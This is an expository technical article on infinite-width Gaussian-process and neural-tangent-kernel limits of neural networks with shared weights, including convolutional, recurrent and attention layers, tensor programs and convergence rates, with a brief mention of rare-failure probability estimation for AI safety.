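# Infinite-width and mean-field theory for networks that share weights: convolution, recurrence and attention

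## Wide networks, shared weights and the independence assumptions

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a vector by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every coordinate. Before training, the weights are random, so the network's output is random too. The distribution of that output is complicated for a small network, but as the layers grow wider it approaches a form that a short calculation can predict, called the network's *width limit*. *Width* means whichever number goes to infinity: neurons per layer in a fully connected network, channels in a convolutional one, hidden size in a recurrent one, and head size or number of heads in attention.

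Radford Neal found the first such limit in the mid-1990s. He wanted to do Bayesian statistics with networks, where prior beliefs about functions are much more meaningful than prior beliefs about individual weights. He proved that a random network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Neal did not give the covariance function, which Williams then calculated for certain weight distributions and nonlinearities in *Computing with infinite networks*. Results for deep networks followed two decades later.

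AI safety researchers also want formulas of this kind because sampling usually misses failures much rarer than 1/N, where N is the number of samples. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in 100 million, a test on a million random inputs has a 99% chance of finding nothing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works on estimating such probabilities from the weights instead. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls sampling "essentially useless" for probabilities well below 1/N and adds that ordinary training may never encounter the dangerous event. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three factors takes roughly three million samples, while measuring the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.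 Multiplying the factors is justified here because the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

### The limit of a fully connected network

The standard derivation, which Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, carried through for deep networks, needs only one layer at a time. Let a layer have $n$ neurons, and let $u_j(x)$ be the *preactivation* of neuron $j$ on input $x$, meaning its value before the nonlinearity $\phi$. Neuron $i$ of the next layer then has preactivation

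$$z_i(x) = b_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,\phi(u_j(x)).$$

The weights are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, and the biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$. Dividing by $n$ keeps the sum finite, since it has $n$ terms, each with variance of order $1/n$.

Hold the previous layer fixed for a moment. The sum then consists of many small independent terms, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian. (If the weights are themselves Gaussian, it is exactly Gaussian at any width.) For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the products of different weights average to zero, which leaves the covariance

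$$\sigma_w^2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi(u_j(x))\,\phi(u_j(x')) + \sigma_b^2.$$

This is still random, because it depends on the previous layer. But it contains an average over $n$ neurons, and as $n$ grows such an average approaches a fixed number. This is *self-averaging*. Replacing the average by its expectation gives the recursion

$$K_{\text{next}}(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(v)] + \sigma_b^2,$$

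where $(u,v)$ is a pair of zero-mean Gaussians with variances $K(x,x)$ and $K(x',x')$ and covariance $K(x,x')$. The function $K$ is the *kernel*: it gives the covariance, or similarity, of the network's values on two inputs. For inputs with $d$ coordinates the recursion starts from $K(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\,(x\cdot x')/d + \sigma_b^2$.

Repeating the argument one layer up requires the neurons $z_1, z_2, \dots$ to be independent of each other. They are independent, even though they all take the same features as input, because different neurons have different weights. This makes their covariance zero, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent.

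That last step is safe only in the limit. Neurons in the first hidden layer are independent because separate weights act on a fixed input. In later layers of finite width, every neuron depends on the same random average, so if that average is large, all of them tend to be large together. Lee and colleagues avoided the difficulty by sending the widths to infinity one layer after another, which doesn't match how networks are built in practice. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, let all the layers grow together. Their proof needs a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, whose joint distribution stays the same under any reordering, and a nonlinearity whose absolute value grows at most linearly, $|\phi(u)| \le c + m|u|$. The usual nonlinearities satisfy this bound, but a function built to turn a Gaussian variable into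 a Cauchy variable, which has no mean, does not.

Let $\phi$ be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and let $x = (1,1)$ and $x' = (1,-1)$, with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases. The starting kernel is $K(x,x) = K(x',x') = 2$ and $K(x,x') = 0$, so $u$ and $v$ are independent Gaussians of variance 2. ReLU keeps half of the mean square, so $\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)^2] = 1$. The mean of $\phi(u)$ is $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.564$, and independence gives $\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(v)] = 1/\pi \approx 0.318$. After one ReLU layer, $K(x,x)$ is still 2, but $K(x,x') \approx 0.637$, so the correlation between the two inputs has risen from 0 to about 0.318.

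For inputs at other angles Lee and colleagues reproduce a closed formula,

$$K_{\text{next}}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{K(x,x)K(x',x')}\,\bigl(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\bigr),$$

in which $\cos\theta$ is the current correlation. A second ReLU layer raises the correlation from 0.318 to 0.494. With enough layers it tends to 1 for every pair of inputs, and the kernel stops distinguishing them.

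In the same example, the covariance of 0.637 fluctuates from one random network to the next by about 0.19 with 100 neurons and by about 0.06 with 1,000. Self-averaging shrinks these fluctuations like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Matthews and colleagues compared sets of 2,000 random ReLU networks with draws from the limiting Gaussian process, and found that the gap shrank with width but grew with the number of layers. They also ran computationally intensive Bayesian inference on networks with three hidden layers of only 50 units. The predictions closely matched those of the Gaussian process on five of six small datasets. On the sixth, which concerned the resistance of yacht hulls, the finite network predicted better than the Gaussian process. Lee and colleagues compared the limit with networks trained by gradient descent. With 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the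 best ReLU-based Gaussian process reached 55.7% accuracy and the best fully connected ReLU network reached 53.1%.

### Random networks, fixed features and changing features

The Gaussian distribution over functions just derived is called the *neural network Gaussian process* (NNGP). It describes a network with random weights and does not involve gradient descent. In the infinite-width limit, conditioning it on data corresponds to training only the output layer and keeping the layers beneath it random.

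Gradient descent on all the weights leads to a different kernel. The *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK, is the inner product of the parameter gradients at two inputs:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f(x), \nabla_\theta f(x') \rangle.$$

By the chain rule, a small training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$ in proportion to $\Theta(x,x')$. That is true of any network, but at finite width the kernel is random and shifts as training proceeds. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that for wide fully connected networks it approaches a fixed function at initialization and then, for smooth enough nonlinearities, stays there throughout training. When each weight matrix is a trainable standard Gaussian matrix times $\sigma_w/\sqrt{n}$, the limit follows the recursion

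$$\Theta_{\text{next}}(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]\,\Theta(x,x') + K_{\text{next}}(x,x').$$

The last term comes from training the newest layer, and the other term comes from training the layers beneath it. In the ReLU example with one hidden layer, $\Theta(x',x') = 4$ and $\Theta(x,x') \approx 0.637$. A small gradient step on $x'$ therefore changes the output at $x$ by about 0.16 times as much as the output at $x'$. In the infinite-width limit, this ratio stays constant throughout training.

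The NTK describes training with fixed features. Each weight moves very little, and the output changes because there are so many weights. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the limitation bluntly: "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." The common claim that no features are learned is a little too strong. Jacot and colleagues noted that the change in each hidden neuron vanishes as width grows but the collective change does not, which is how the lower layers contribute. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) also narrows the claim, noting that a much-cited comparison concerned a network with one hidden layer and an identity activation.

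A *mean-field limit* describes training in which the features do change. The output carries a factor of $1/n$ instead of the kernel limit's $1/\sqrt{n}$ (*The Physics of Data and Tasks*, 2025), so individual neurons have to move appreciably before the output does. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) treated the neurons as particles in a gas. They represented the neurons by a probability distribution over neuron parameters and derived a partial differential equation for how that distribution evolves. Each neuron responds to the others only through the distribution as a whole. The approximation is good when neurons far outnumber the parameters of a single neuron and the training steps are small. In one experiment, with 800 neurons and 40-dimensional inputs, histograms of the trained weights closely followed the equation's solution.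 The theorem covers two-layer networks that see each training example once, a setting far simpler than modern architectures.

Some papers on how signals pass through random networks also use the name "mean field theory" for the covariance recursion at initialization, which involves no training.

### Where networks reuse weights

*Weight sharing* means using the same parameters more than once in one computation. The derivation above already involves a little of it, since the same weights process $x$ and $x'$. If each input had its own independent random network, the covariance between the two outputs would be zero and the kernel would be trivial.

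A convolutional network slides a small filter across an image and applies identical weights at every position, over a thousand times for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. These uses happen side by side. In a recurrent network they happen in succession: the network reads a sequence one element at a time and updates its state by

$$s_t = \phi(W s_{t-1} + U\xi_t + b),$$

where $\xi_t$ is the current element. The result of one multiplication by $W$ thus feeds into the next.

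An attention layer takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector. Three matrices, the same for all tokens, turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The *attention score* of two tokens is the scaled dot product of one's query with the other's key. For each query, the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer outputs the average of the values using those weights.

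Some networks also use both a matrix and its transpose. A tied autoencoder, for example, compresses its input with $W$ and reconstructs it with $W^\top$. Training even a plain fully connected network with backpropagation involves similar weight sharing, because the backward pass multiplies the error signal by $W^\top$ wherever the forward pass multiplied by $W$.

Networks that share weights can still have a width limit. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fortuin, 2021) lists proofs of Gaussian limits for convolutional, recurrent and attention networks. The limit may differ from that of the *untied copy*, which is the same architecture with an independent matrix for every use. Comparing the two limits isolates the effect of sharing.

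### What derivations treat as independent

Derivations of width limits rely on as many as five independence assumptions, which concern neurons, positions or steps, forward and backward weights, attention scores and values, and the weights after training. Each can hold or fail on its own, so a proof of one is no evidence for another.

The central limit argument requires independence between neurons. In fully connected networks, this holds in the limit, with the $1/\sqrt{n}$ errors computed above, provided that every hidden layer becomes wide. If one layer stays narrow, the neurons above it continue to share its randomness. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) shows that the limit is then a chain of Gaussian processes, each feeding the next.

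A derivation may also treat a shared matrix as if it had separate weights at each position or time step. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) reports that studies of infinitely wide recurrent networks commonly conclude that signals propagate as if the weights were separate. Yang (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, found that the theories with shared and separate weights agree for simple recurrent networks, but not in general for gated ones, which use multiplicative gates to control what the state retains. Even for simple networks, a derivation that assumes separate weights can get the variance right at every step but miss the correlation between steps. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, computed the covariance between the vectors $Ws_{t-1}$ and $Ws_{r-1}$ at two different steps. It equals the average product of the two earlier states, which is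 generally not zero, whereas with separate weights the covariance is zero.

The *gradient independence assumption* is the heuristic that the transposed matrices in backpropagation are independent of the matrices in the forward pass. This is literally false, since they contain the same numbers. But Yang proved in the 2020 paper that the heuristic gives the correct NTK at initialization if the output weights have mean zero, are independent of all other parameters, and appear nowhere else in the network. These conditions are easy to check. A simple recurrent network with a random output layer meets them, even though its steps are correlated. A fully connected network that averages its last layer does not, and in Yang's example of such a network, the heuristic predicts gradient coordinates with mean 0 when the true mean is 2. Treating repeated uses of the backward matrix at different steps as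 independent of each other would require a further assumption.

In attention, the scores and the values come from the same token vectors. Treating the softmax weights as constants, or as random numbers independent of the values, reduces the output to an ordinary weighted sum. Separate random matrices for queries, keys and values make independence plausible, but independence alone does not make the output Gaussian. If the scores stay random in the limit, the output's variance is also random, so its distribution is not Gaussian. Whether they stay random depends on how the layer scales its dot products and on which quantity goes to infinity.

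Training can break the independence of entries within a single weight matrix. The entries of $W$ are independent at initialization, but the first gradient step adds a product of forward and backward vectors, both of which can depend on the random weights already in the network. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) calculates the effect for a linear network after one step. The true width limit contains a deterministic correction that disappears if an independent copy replaces $W^\top$. At fixed depth, increasing the width does not remove this correction, and later steps add more, one for each pairing of a new pass with an earlier one. A gradient calculation that is exact at initialization can therefore be wrong after one update.

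## Writing the network as a program and applying the limit rule

Deriving a width limit starts with writing the network as a list of lines, each of which either multiplies a vector by a matrix or applies a function coordinate by coordinate. Yang introduced these lists, called *tensor programs*, in the 2019 paper on weight sharing. Before that, each new architecture needed its own derivation. In *Tensor Programs I* (2019), Yang rebuilt the theory around a simpler language and showed how to express the standard architectures in it, including recurrent networks and transformers.

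### From architecture to program

A network with one hidden layer takes six lines if it runs on two inputs, $x$ and $x'$:

$$\begin{aligned} g &= W_0 x, & g' &= W_0 x',\\ h &= \phi(g), & h' &= \phi(g'),\\ y &= W_1 h, & y' &= W_1 h'. \end{aligned}$$

Both matrices appear twice, once for each input. The program has to include all the inputs of interest, because it must compute two outputs to give their covariance.

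The next decision is which dimensions go to infinity. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) calls a dimension a hidden width if one matrix multiplication produces a vector of that size and a later one takes as input that vector or something computed from it. Here the hidden layer size $n$ is a hidden width, but the input size $d$ and the number of outputs are not. The program also stays fixed while $n$ grows, so a limit derived for 50 time steps need not hold for a network whose number of steps grows with its width.

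Because $d$ is fixed, the law of large numbers doesn't apply to sums over the input's coordinates. But we don't have to take a limit for $g$ and $g'$, because they are exactly Gaussian at any width. Yang therefore starts the program from $W_0x$ and $W_0x'$ and treats them, like the biases, as random vectors with a known distribution.

It remains to mark every matrix that appears on more than one line. In common architectures these are as follows.

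| Architecture | Vectors in the program | Matrices that appear repeatedly | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | One per layer and input | Each weight matrix, once per input | Neurons per layer |
| Recurrent | One state per time step | The recurrent and input matrices, at every step | Hidden size |
| Convolutional | One per position, with a coordinate for each channel | One matrix per filter offset, at every position | Channels |
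| Attention | A query, a key and a value per token | The three projection matrices, at every token | Head size |

A 3-by-3 filter thus becomes nine matrices, each of which multiplies the vectors at nearly all positions of the image.

The coordinatewise functions can take several vectors at once, so they can express residual connections and the gates of recurrent networks. If the program contains the whole batch of inputs, they can also express batch normalization, which normalizes each neuron using its mean and standard deviation over the batch. Layer normalization uses the mean and standard deviation over all the neurons for a single input, so it requires an extra kind of line that averages the coordinates of a vector and returns a number.

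### The covariance rule

In a wide random network, the coordinates of each vector behave like independent draws from a single distribution. Let $Z^h$ be a random variable with that distribution for the vector $h$. Coordinates with the same index in different vectors can be correlated, so these variables have a joint distribution, and computing the limit means finding it. Coordinatewise lines are easy: $Z^{\phi(g)} = \phi(Z^g)$. The products of matrices and vectors are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

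$$\operatorname{Cov}(Z^{Wh}, Z^{W'h'}) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } W \text{ and } W' \text{ are different matrices},\\ \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[Z^h Z^{h'}] & \text{if they are the same matrix}.\end{cases}$$

Here the entries of $W$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, where $n$ is the length of $h$. Setting $h' = h$ gives the variance of a single product. The expectation depends only on earlier lines, so we can compute the covariances in order from the top of the program. For the six lines above, this gives the kernel recursion of a fully connected network.

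A program with 100 products has 5,050 variances and covariances to compute. Most are integrals over two Gaussian variables, which have closed formulas for ReLU and a few other functions. Batch normalization is harder because it takes one argument for each input in the batch. A batch of 32 requires a 32-dimensional integral, though Yang gives a formula that reduces it to one dimension when ReLU follows the normalization.

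Yang's *master theorem* makes the rule rigorous. If $g^1,\dots,g^M$ are the starting vectors and matrix products of a program, then as $n$ grows,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi(g^1_i,\dots,g^M_i)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}\,\psi(Z^{g^1},\dots,Z^{g^M})$$

with probability one. The function $\psi$ and the functions inside the program may grow almost as fast as $e^{x^2}$, and they need not be smooth.

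Suppose the network outputs $v\cdot h/\sqrt{n}$, where $v$ is a vector of independent Gaussian weights with variance $\sigma_v^2$ that appears nowhere else in the program. For given hidden vectors, the outputs on different inputs are exactly jointly Gaussian, and two inputs with hidden vectors $h$ and $h'$ have output covariance $\sigma_v^2\,(h\cdot h')/n$. By the master theorem, this covariance approaches the constant $\sigma_v^2\,\mathbb{E}[Z^hZ^{h'}]$, so the outputs are jointly Gaussian in the limit.

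Yang tested the prediction on recurrent networks with 1,000 neurons. Each network read the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and a shorter version without "quick" and "lazy", and gave one output after every word, 16 in all. Across 100 random networks, the covariances between outputs typically varied by less than a tenth of their predicted values. In the limit, the output after "lazy" in the longer sentence is strongly correlated with the output after "dog" in the shorter one, because the sentences up to that point are similar, even though the two words' vectors are not. The words come at steps 8 and 7, so a copy with untied weights would lose the part of this correlation that passes through the recurrent matrix.

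### Why the rule tolerates reuse

The derivation for fully connected networks holds one layer fixed and treats the next weight matrix as independent of it. A recurrent network reuses the same matrix at each step, so the state that the matrix multiplies already depends on it. Gaussian conditioning solves this problem. Yang traces the technique to Erwin Bolthausen's 2012 work on spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets.

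Suppose that the program has computed $g_1 = Wh_1$ and now needs $Wh_2$. Split $h_2$ into a multiple of $h_1$ and a remainder $r$ perpendicular to $h_1$:

$$h_2 = \alpha h_1 + r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{h_1\cdot h_2}{h_1\cdot h_1}, \qquad Wh_2 = \alpha g_1 + Wr.$$

The term $\alpha g_1$ is a multiple of a vector the program has already computed. Knowing $g_1$ tells us how $W$ acts along $h_1$ but not how it acts in perpendicular directions, since jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So $Wr$ is a fresh Gaussian vector whose coordinates have variance $\sigma_w^2\,|r|^2/n$. This remains true if the program computed $h_2$ from $g_1$, as a recurrent network does, because fixing $h_1$ and $g_1$ also fixes $r$, and the program has not yet applied $W$ in that direction.

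After $k$ products with $W$, the same argument works with $\alpha_1h_1 + \dots + \alpha_kh_k$ in place of $\alpha h_1$. The new product is then $\alpha_1g_1 + \dots + \alpha_kg_k$ plus fresh Gaussian noise.

The covariance rule now follows from self-averaging. As $n$ grows, $\alpha$ approaches the fixed number $\mathbb{E}[Z^{h_1}Z^{h_2}]/\mathbb{E}[(Z^{h_1})^2]$. The variance of $g_1$ is $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[(Z^{h_1})^2]$, and the covariance between $g_1$ and $Wh_2$ is $\alpha$ times this variance, which gives $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[Z^{h_1}Z^{h_2}]$, as the rule states. The averages needed on each line involve only the lines above it, so we can apply the argument line by line without circularity.

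When $h_2$ is a multiple of $h_1$, the remainder is zero and the second product adds no randomness. Agazzi and colleagues rewrite such lines as combinations of earlier products.

### One matrix, two vectors

Let $a$ be a vector of $n$ independent standard Gaussians, let $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, and consider the program

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a),\quad g_1 = Wh_1,\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1),\quad g_2 = Wh_2,\quad s = g_1 + g_2,$$

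followed by the output $v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(s)/\sqrt{n}$ with $\sigma_v^2 = 1$.

ReLU halves the mean square of a zero-mean Gaussian, so $\mathbb{E}[(Z^{h_1})^2] = 1/2$ and $g_1$ has variance $2\times 1/2 = 1$. By the same calculation, $g_2$ has variance 1. The covariance between $g_1$ and $g_2$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}[Z^{h_1}Z^{h_2}]$. Since $a$ and $g_1$ are independent in the limit, this expectation is the product of two means, each equal to $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$, so the covariance is $2 \times (1/\sqrt{2\pi})^2 = 1/\pi \approx 0.318$.

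In the untied copy, a separate matrix multiplies $h_2$. Each product still has variance 1, but their covariance is 0, so the sum $s$ has variance 2 instead of $2 + 2/\pi \approx 2.637$. The output's variance is half that of $s$, so the untied copy gives 1 instead of 1.318, which is 24% too low. Checking each product separately would not reveal the mistake.

Gaussian conditioning gives the same numbers. The coefficient $\alpha$ approaches 0.318, so in the limit $g_2$ equals $0.318\,g_1$ plus independent noise of variance $1 - 0.318^2 \approx 0.899$.

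At finite width, the covariance $2\,(h_1\cdot h_2)/n$ varies from one random network to the next. Its standard deviation is about 0.12 with 100 neurons and 0.036 with 1,000, so the effect of sharing is visible even in fairly narrow networks.

If tanh replaces ReLU, the covariance drops to 0, because tanh of a zero-mean Gaussian has mean zero. The shared and untied versions of this program then have the same limit. Adding the same bias vector before each tanh would make $h_1$ and $h_2$ correlated, and the two limits would differ again. Computing the covariance is therefore safer than guessing from the architecture whether sharing matters.

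### Reuse that needs more than the rule

The covariance rule applies when a matrix multiplies any number of different vectors, including vectors computed with the same matrix, as in $W(Wh)$. It does not apply to $W^\top(Wh)$, which stays correlated with $h$ and needs an extra term. *Tensor Programs III* (Yang, 2020) proves a master theorem that includes this term, for functions that grow no faster than a polynomial. Backpropagation also uses transposes, but at initialization the extra term vanishes if the output weights meet the conditions that justify the gradient independence assumption.

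The forward pass must also satisfy the requirement that the output weights $v$ appear nowhere else. Some language models violate it by using the same matrix to turn words into vectors at the input and to score words at the output, so the argument for a Gaussian output does not apply to them.

Attention scores are dot products, so a program that computes them needs a line that returns a single number. As the width $n$ grows, this number approaches a constant if the layer divides it by $n$, but stays random if the layer divides it by $\sqrt{n}$. A constant causes no difficulty, because later functions can treat it as a fixed parameter.

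### How quickly networks approach the limit

Yang's master theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not show whether a network with 1,000 neurons is close to its limit. In simulations of a simple recurrent network, a gated one, a transformer and a network with batch normalization, Yang found that the relative error of the kernel fell like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for widths $n$ from 32 to 8,192. In July 2026 Agazzi and colleagues proved a bound with this rate for programs that can reuse their matrices.

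They measure the error by the *Wasserstein distance*. To compute it for two random vectors, pair up their values so that the gaps within pairs are as small as possible on average. The remaining average gap is the distance. (More generally, a parameter $p \ge 1$ sets how heavily large gaps count.) Let $h^{(\ell)}$ be the vector on line $\ell$ of the finite network, $n_\ell$ its length, and $\bar h^{(\ell)}$ its counterpart in the limit. If every coordinatewise function is Lipschitz, meaning that there is a ceiling on how steep it can be, then

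$$\mathcal{W}_p\!\left(\Bigl(\tfrac{h^{(\ell)}}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\Bigr)_{\ell},\;\Bigl(\tfrac{\bar h^{(\ell)}}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\Bigr)_{\ell}\right)\;\le\; c\sum_{\text{hidden widths } m}\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The bound covers all lines of the program jointly, so it includes the correlations that sharing creates between steps or positions. It also holds however the widths grow relative to each other. If three hidden layers have widths 10,000, 10,000 and 100, the sum of the inverse square roots of the widths is 0.12. The narrow layer contributes 0.1 of this, so widening the other two would improve the bound only slightly.

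The proof compares the finite network with its limit line by line. When a line multiplies by a matrix, both results are Gaussian given the earlier lines, and the proof builds them from the same noise. They then differ only because averages such as $\alpha$ and $|r|^2/n$ are not exactly at their limits. These errors are of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a Lipschitz function magnifies them by at most a bounded factor.

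The constant $c$ depends on the program, its inputs and its functions, but not on the widths. Making every hidden layer four times wider therefore halves the bound. Agazzi and colleagues give no number for $c$, and without one the theorem cannot show that any particular width is enough. Unrolling a recurrent network for more steps produces a new program with a new constant.

The constant is likely to be large when a matrix multiplies a vector that is almost a linear combination of earlier ones, because $r is then short. The proof relies on how sensitive the length of $r$ is to small errors in the averages, and this sensitivity grows without limit as $r$ shrinks. Deep ReLU networks produce such vectors, since the correlation between any two inputs tends to 1 with depth. The actual error may still be small in these cases, but the theorem would not estimate it well.

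Yang's theorem, in return, covers more functions, including squaring and step functions. Neither is Lipschitz, because the slope of a parabola grows without limit and a step function jumps. The Lipschitz condition also excludes multiplying two unbounded vectors coordinate by coordinate, as some gated layers do, but ReLU and tanh satisfy it. Both theorems assume Gaussian weights at initialization.

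For fully connected networks, a 2023 result by Trevisan, cited by Agazzi and colleagues, improves the error from order $1/\sqrt{n}$ to order $1/n$. The kernel of a single random network still fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, but upward and downward fluctuations largely cancel in the distribution of outputs over many networks.

Agazzi and colleagues tested convergence in simulations by sampling 5,000 networks at each width for several architectures and comparing the distribution of outputs with the limit. They designed the experiment to reveal the faster rate in fully connected networks. For the other architectures, they treat the results only as evidence that the outputs converge, as their theorem predicts. On a log-log plot, errors of order $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$ have slopes of −1 and −0.5. The measured slopes were −0.92 for a four-layer fully connected network, −0.80 for a residual network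 and −0.58 for a recurrent network unrolled for five steps. Agazzi and colleagues expect sampling noise to pull the slopes toward −0.5 at large widths. But the noise from a fixed sample of 5,000 networks does not shrink as the networks get wider, so it should pull the slopes toward 0. The true rates are therefore probably faster than the measured ones, but −0.58 is still only weak evidence that a network with shared weights can converge faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

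Agazzi and colleagues extend their theorem to programs with lines that return averaged dot products. This covers layer normalization, as well as attention that divides its scores by $n$. The bound has the same form, but the head size now counts as a hidden width because the scores sum over it. The extension also requires non-degeneracy, meaning that in the limit no matrix product in the program is a linear combination of the others. A prompt that contains the same token twice breaks this condition if the token vectors carry no information about position, since both occurrences then have the same query. Rewriting the program to compute that query only once fixes the problem. Deeper in the network such rewriting can fail, because a linear relation that involves averages may hold exactly in the limit but only approximately at finite width. The extension gives no bound for standard transformers,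 which divide their scores by $\sqrt{n}$.

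## Computing the kernel of a convolutional network

Each layer of a convolutional network holds a stack of images, called channels, instead of a list of neurons. A color photograph enters as three channels (red, green and blue), and a hidden layer may have hundreds. Each channel of the next layer has its own filter, which slides over all the current channels at once. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) and *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes* (Garriga-Alonso, Rasmussen and Aitchison, 2018) independently derived the limit of these networks as the number of channels grows. The limit is again a Gaussian process, but computing its kernel can require covariances between different positions in the two input images.

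### Why channels count as width

Take a row of $d$ pixels, joined into a ring so that every position has neighbors on both sides, and a filter that reaches $k$ positions each way. At position $\alpha$, channel $i$ of the next layer has the preactivation

$$z_{i,\alpha}(x) = b_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k} W_{ij,\beta}\,\phi(u_{j,\alpha+\beta}(x)),$$

where $n$ is the number of channels in the current layer. The weights are independent with mean zero and variance $v_\beta\sigma_w^2/n$. The fractions $v_\beta$ sum to one and are usually all equal to $1/(2k+1)$.

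The fully connected derivation relied on sums over many independent neurons. In a convolutional network, channels can take the place of those neurons because each has its own filter, but positions within a channel are not independent because they share that filter. A 3-by-3 filter on a single channel has nine random weights whatever the image size, so even an average over all positions depends on those nine numbers. A large image is therefore not enough for the limit, and Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) point out in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* that the theory works for small images as long as there are many channels.

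In the limit, different channels are independent, but different positions within a channel stay correlated.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues first send the channel counts to infinity one layer after another, as Lee and colleagues did for fully connected networks. Novak and colleagues let all the hidden layers grow together, at any relative rates. Their proof requires a continuous nonlinearity whose slope grows at most exponentially. Both groups use Gaussian weights, but *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (2026) shows that non-Gaussian weights also lead to a Gaussian process. The kernel can then differ from the one for Gaussian weights, because it depends on the variances of the weights and on the distribution of the first layer's preactivations.

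### The recursion over pairs of positions

Let $K_{\alpha\alpha'}(x,x')$ be the covariance between a channel's preactivation at position $\alpha$ on input $x$ and the same channel's preactivation at position $\alpha'$ on input $x'$. Each layer updates this covariance in two steps.

The nonlinearity comes first. For every pair of positions, compute

$$F_{\alpha\alpha'}(x,x') = \mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(v)],$$

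where $u$ and $v$ are zero-mean Gaussians with variances $K_{\alpha\alpha}(x,x)$ and $K_{\alpha'\alpha'}(x',x')$ and covariance $K_{\alpha\alpha'}(x,x')$. This is the same expectation as in a fully connected network, so the closed formula for ReLU still applies.

Then average over the filter window:

$$K^{\text{next}}_{\alpha\alpha'}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k} v_\beta\,F_{\alpha+\beta,\,\alpha'+\beta}(x,x').$$

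The formula has only one sum over offsets because the weights at different offsets are independent. A product of two weights averages to zero unless both come from the same offset, so each term uses the same offset in both windows. For the first layer, the product of the pixel values at $\alpha$ in $x$ and $\alpha'$ in $x'$, averaged over the input channels, replaces $F_{\alpha\alpha'}$.

Since both windows shift by the same amount, the displacement $\alpha'-\alpha$ stays the same from layer to layer. A covariance between positions five pixels apart therefore depends only on earlier covariances at the same displacement and on the variances at single positions. Covariances at equal positions never depend on those at unequal ones, so they can be computed alone if the output layer needs nothing else.

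In two dimensions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ become pairs of coordinates. If the network pads the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, the terms that fall outside the image vanish. Skipping positions (a stride) and averaging small blocks of positions are both linear, so applying either one, as a matrix $B$, before the nonlinearity changes the covariance matrix $K$ to $BKB^\top$. A stride only selects entries of $K$, but block averaging combines covariances at equal and unequal positions, so computing the kernel of a network with even one averaging layer requires some of the unequal-position covariances.

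### What the output layer keeps

A classifier has to turn its last convolutional layer, which has a value for every channel and position, into a few outputs. One common method flattens the layer into a long vector and gives every entry its own output weight, with variance $\sigma_w^2/(nd)$. Weights at different positions are independent, so the kernel contains only equal-position terms:

$$K^{\text{flat}}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{d}\sum_{\alpha}F_{\alpha\alpha}(x,x').$$

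The other method, *global average pooling*, averages each channel over all positions and gives the average a single output weight, with variance $\sigma_w^2/n$. Multiplying two such averages produces every pair of positions:

$$K^{\text{pool}}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{d^2}\sum_{\alpha,\alpha'}F_{\alpha\alpha'}(x,x').$$

The flattened kernel is the same as that of a *locally connected network*, which has a separate filter and bias at every position. This kernel depends only on equal-position covariances, and these agree in every layer of the two networks. The covariance at position $\alpha$ involves only the filter applied at $\alpha$, which has the same distribution in both networks. The covariances therefore agree in the first layer, and if they agree in one layer, they agree in the next. So without pooling, weight sharing has no effect on the Gaussian process. Shifting an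 image still shifts the hidden layers of a convolutional network, but this property does not affect the distribution of its outputs.

Separate filters make the preactivations at different positions independent, so their covariance is zero, while a shared filter generally makes them correlated. With pooling, this difference affects the output.

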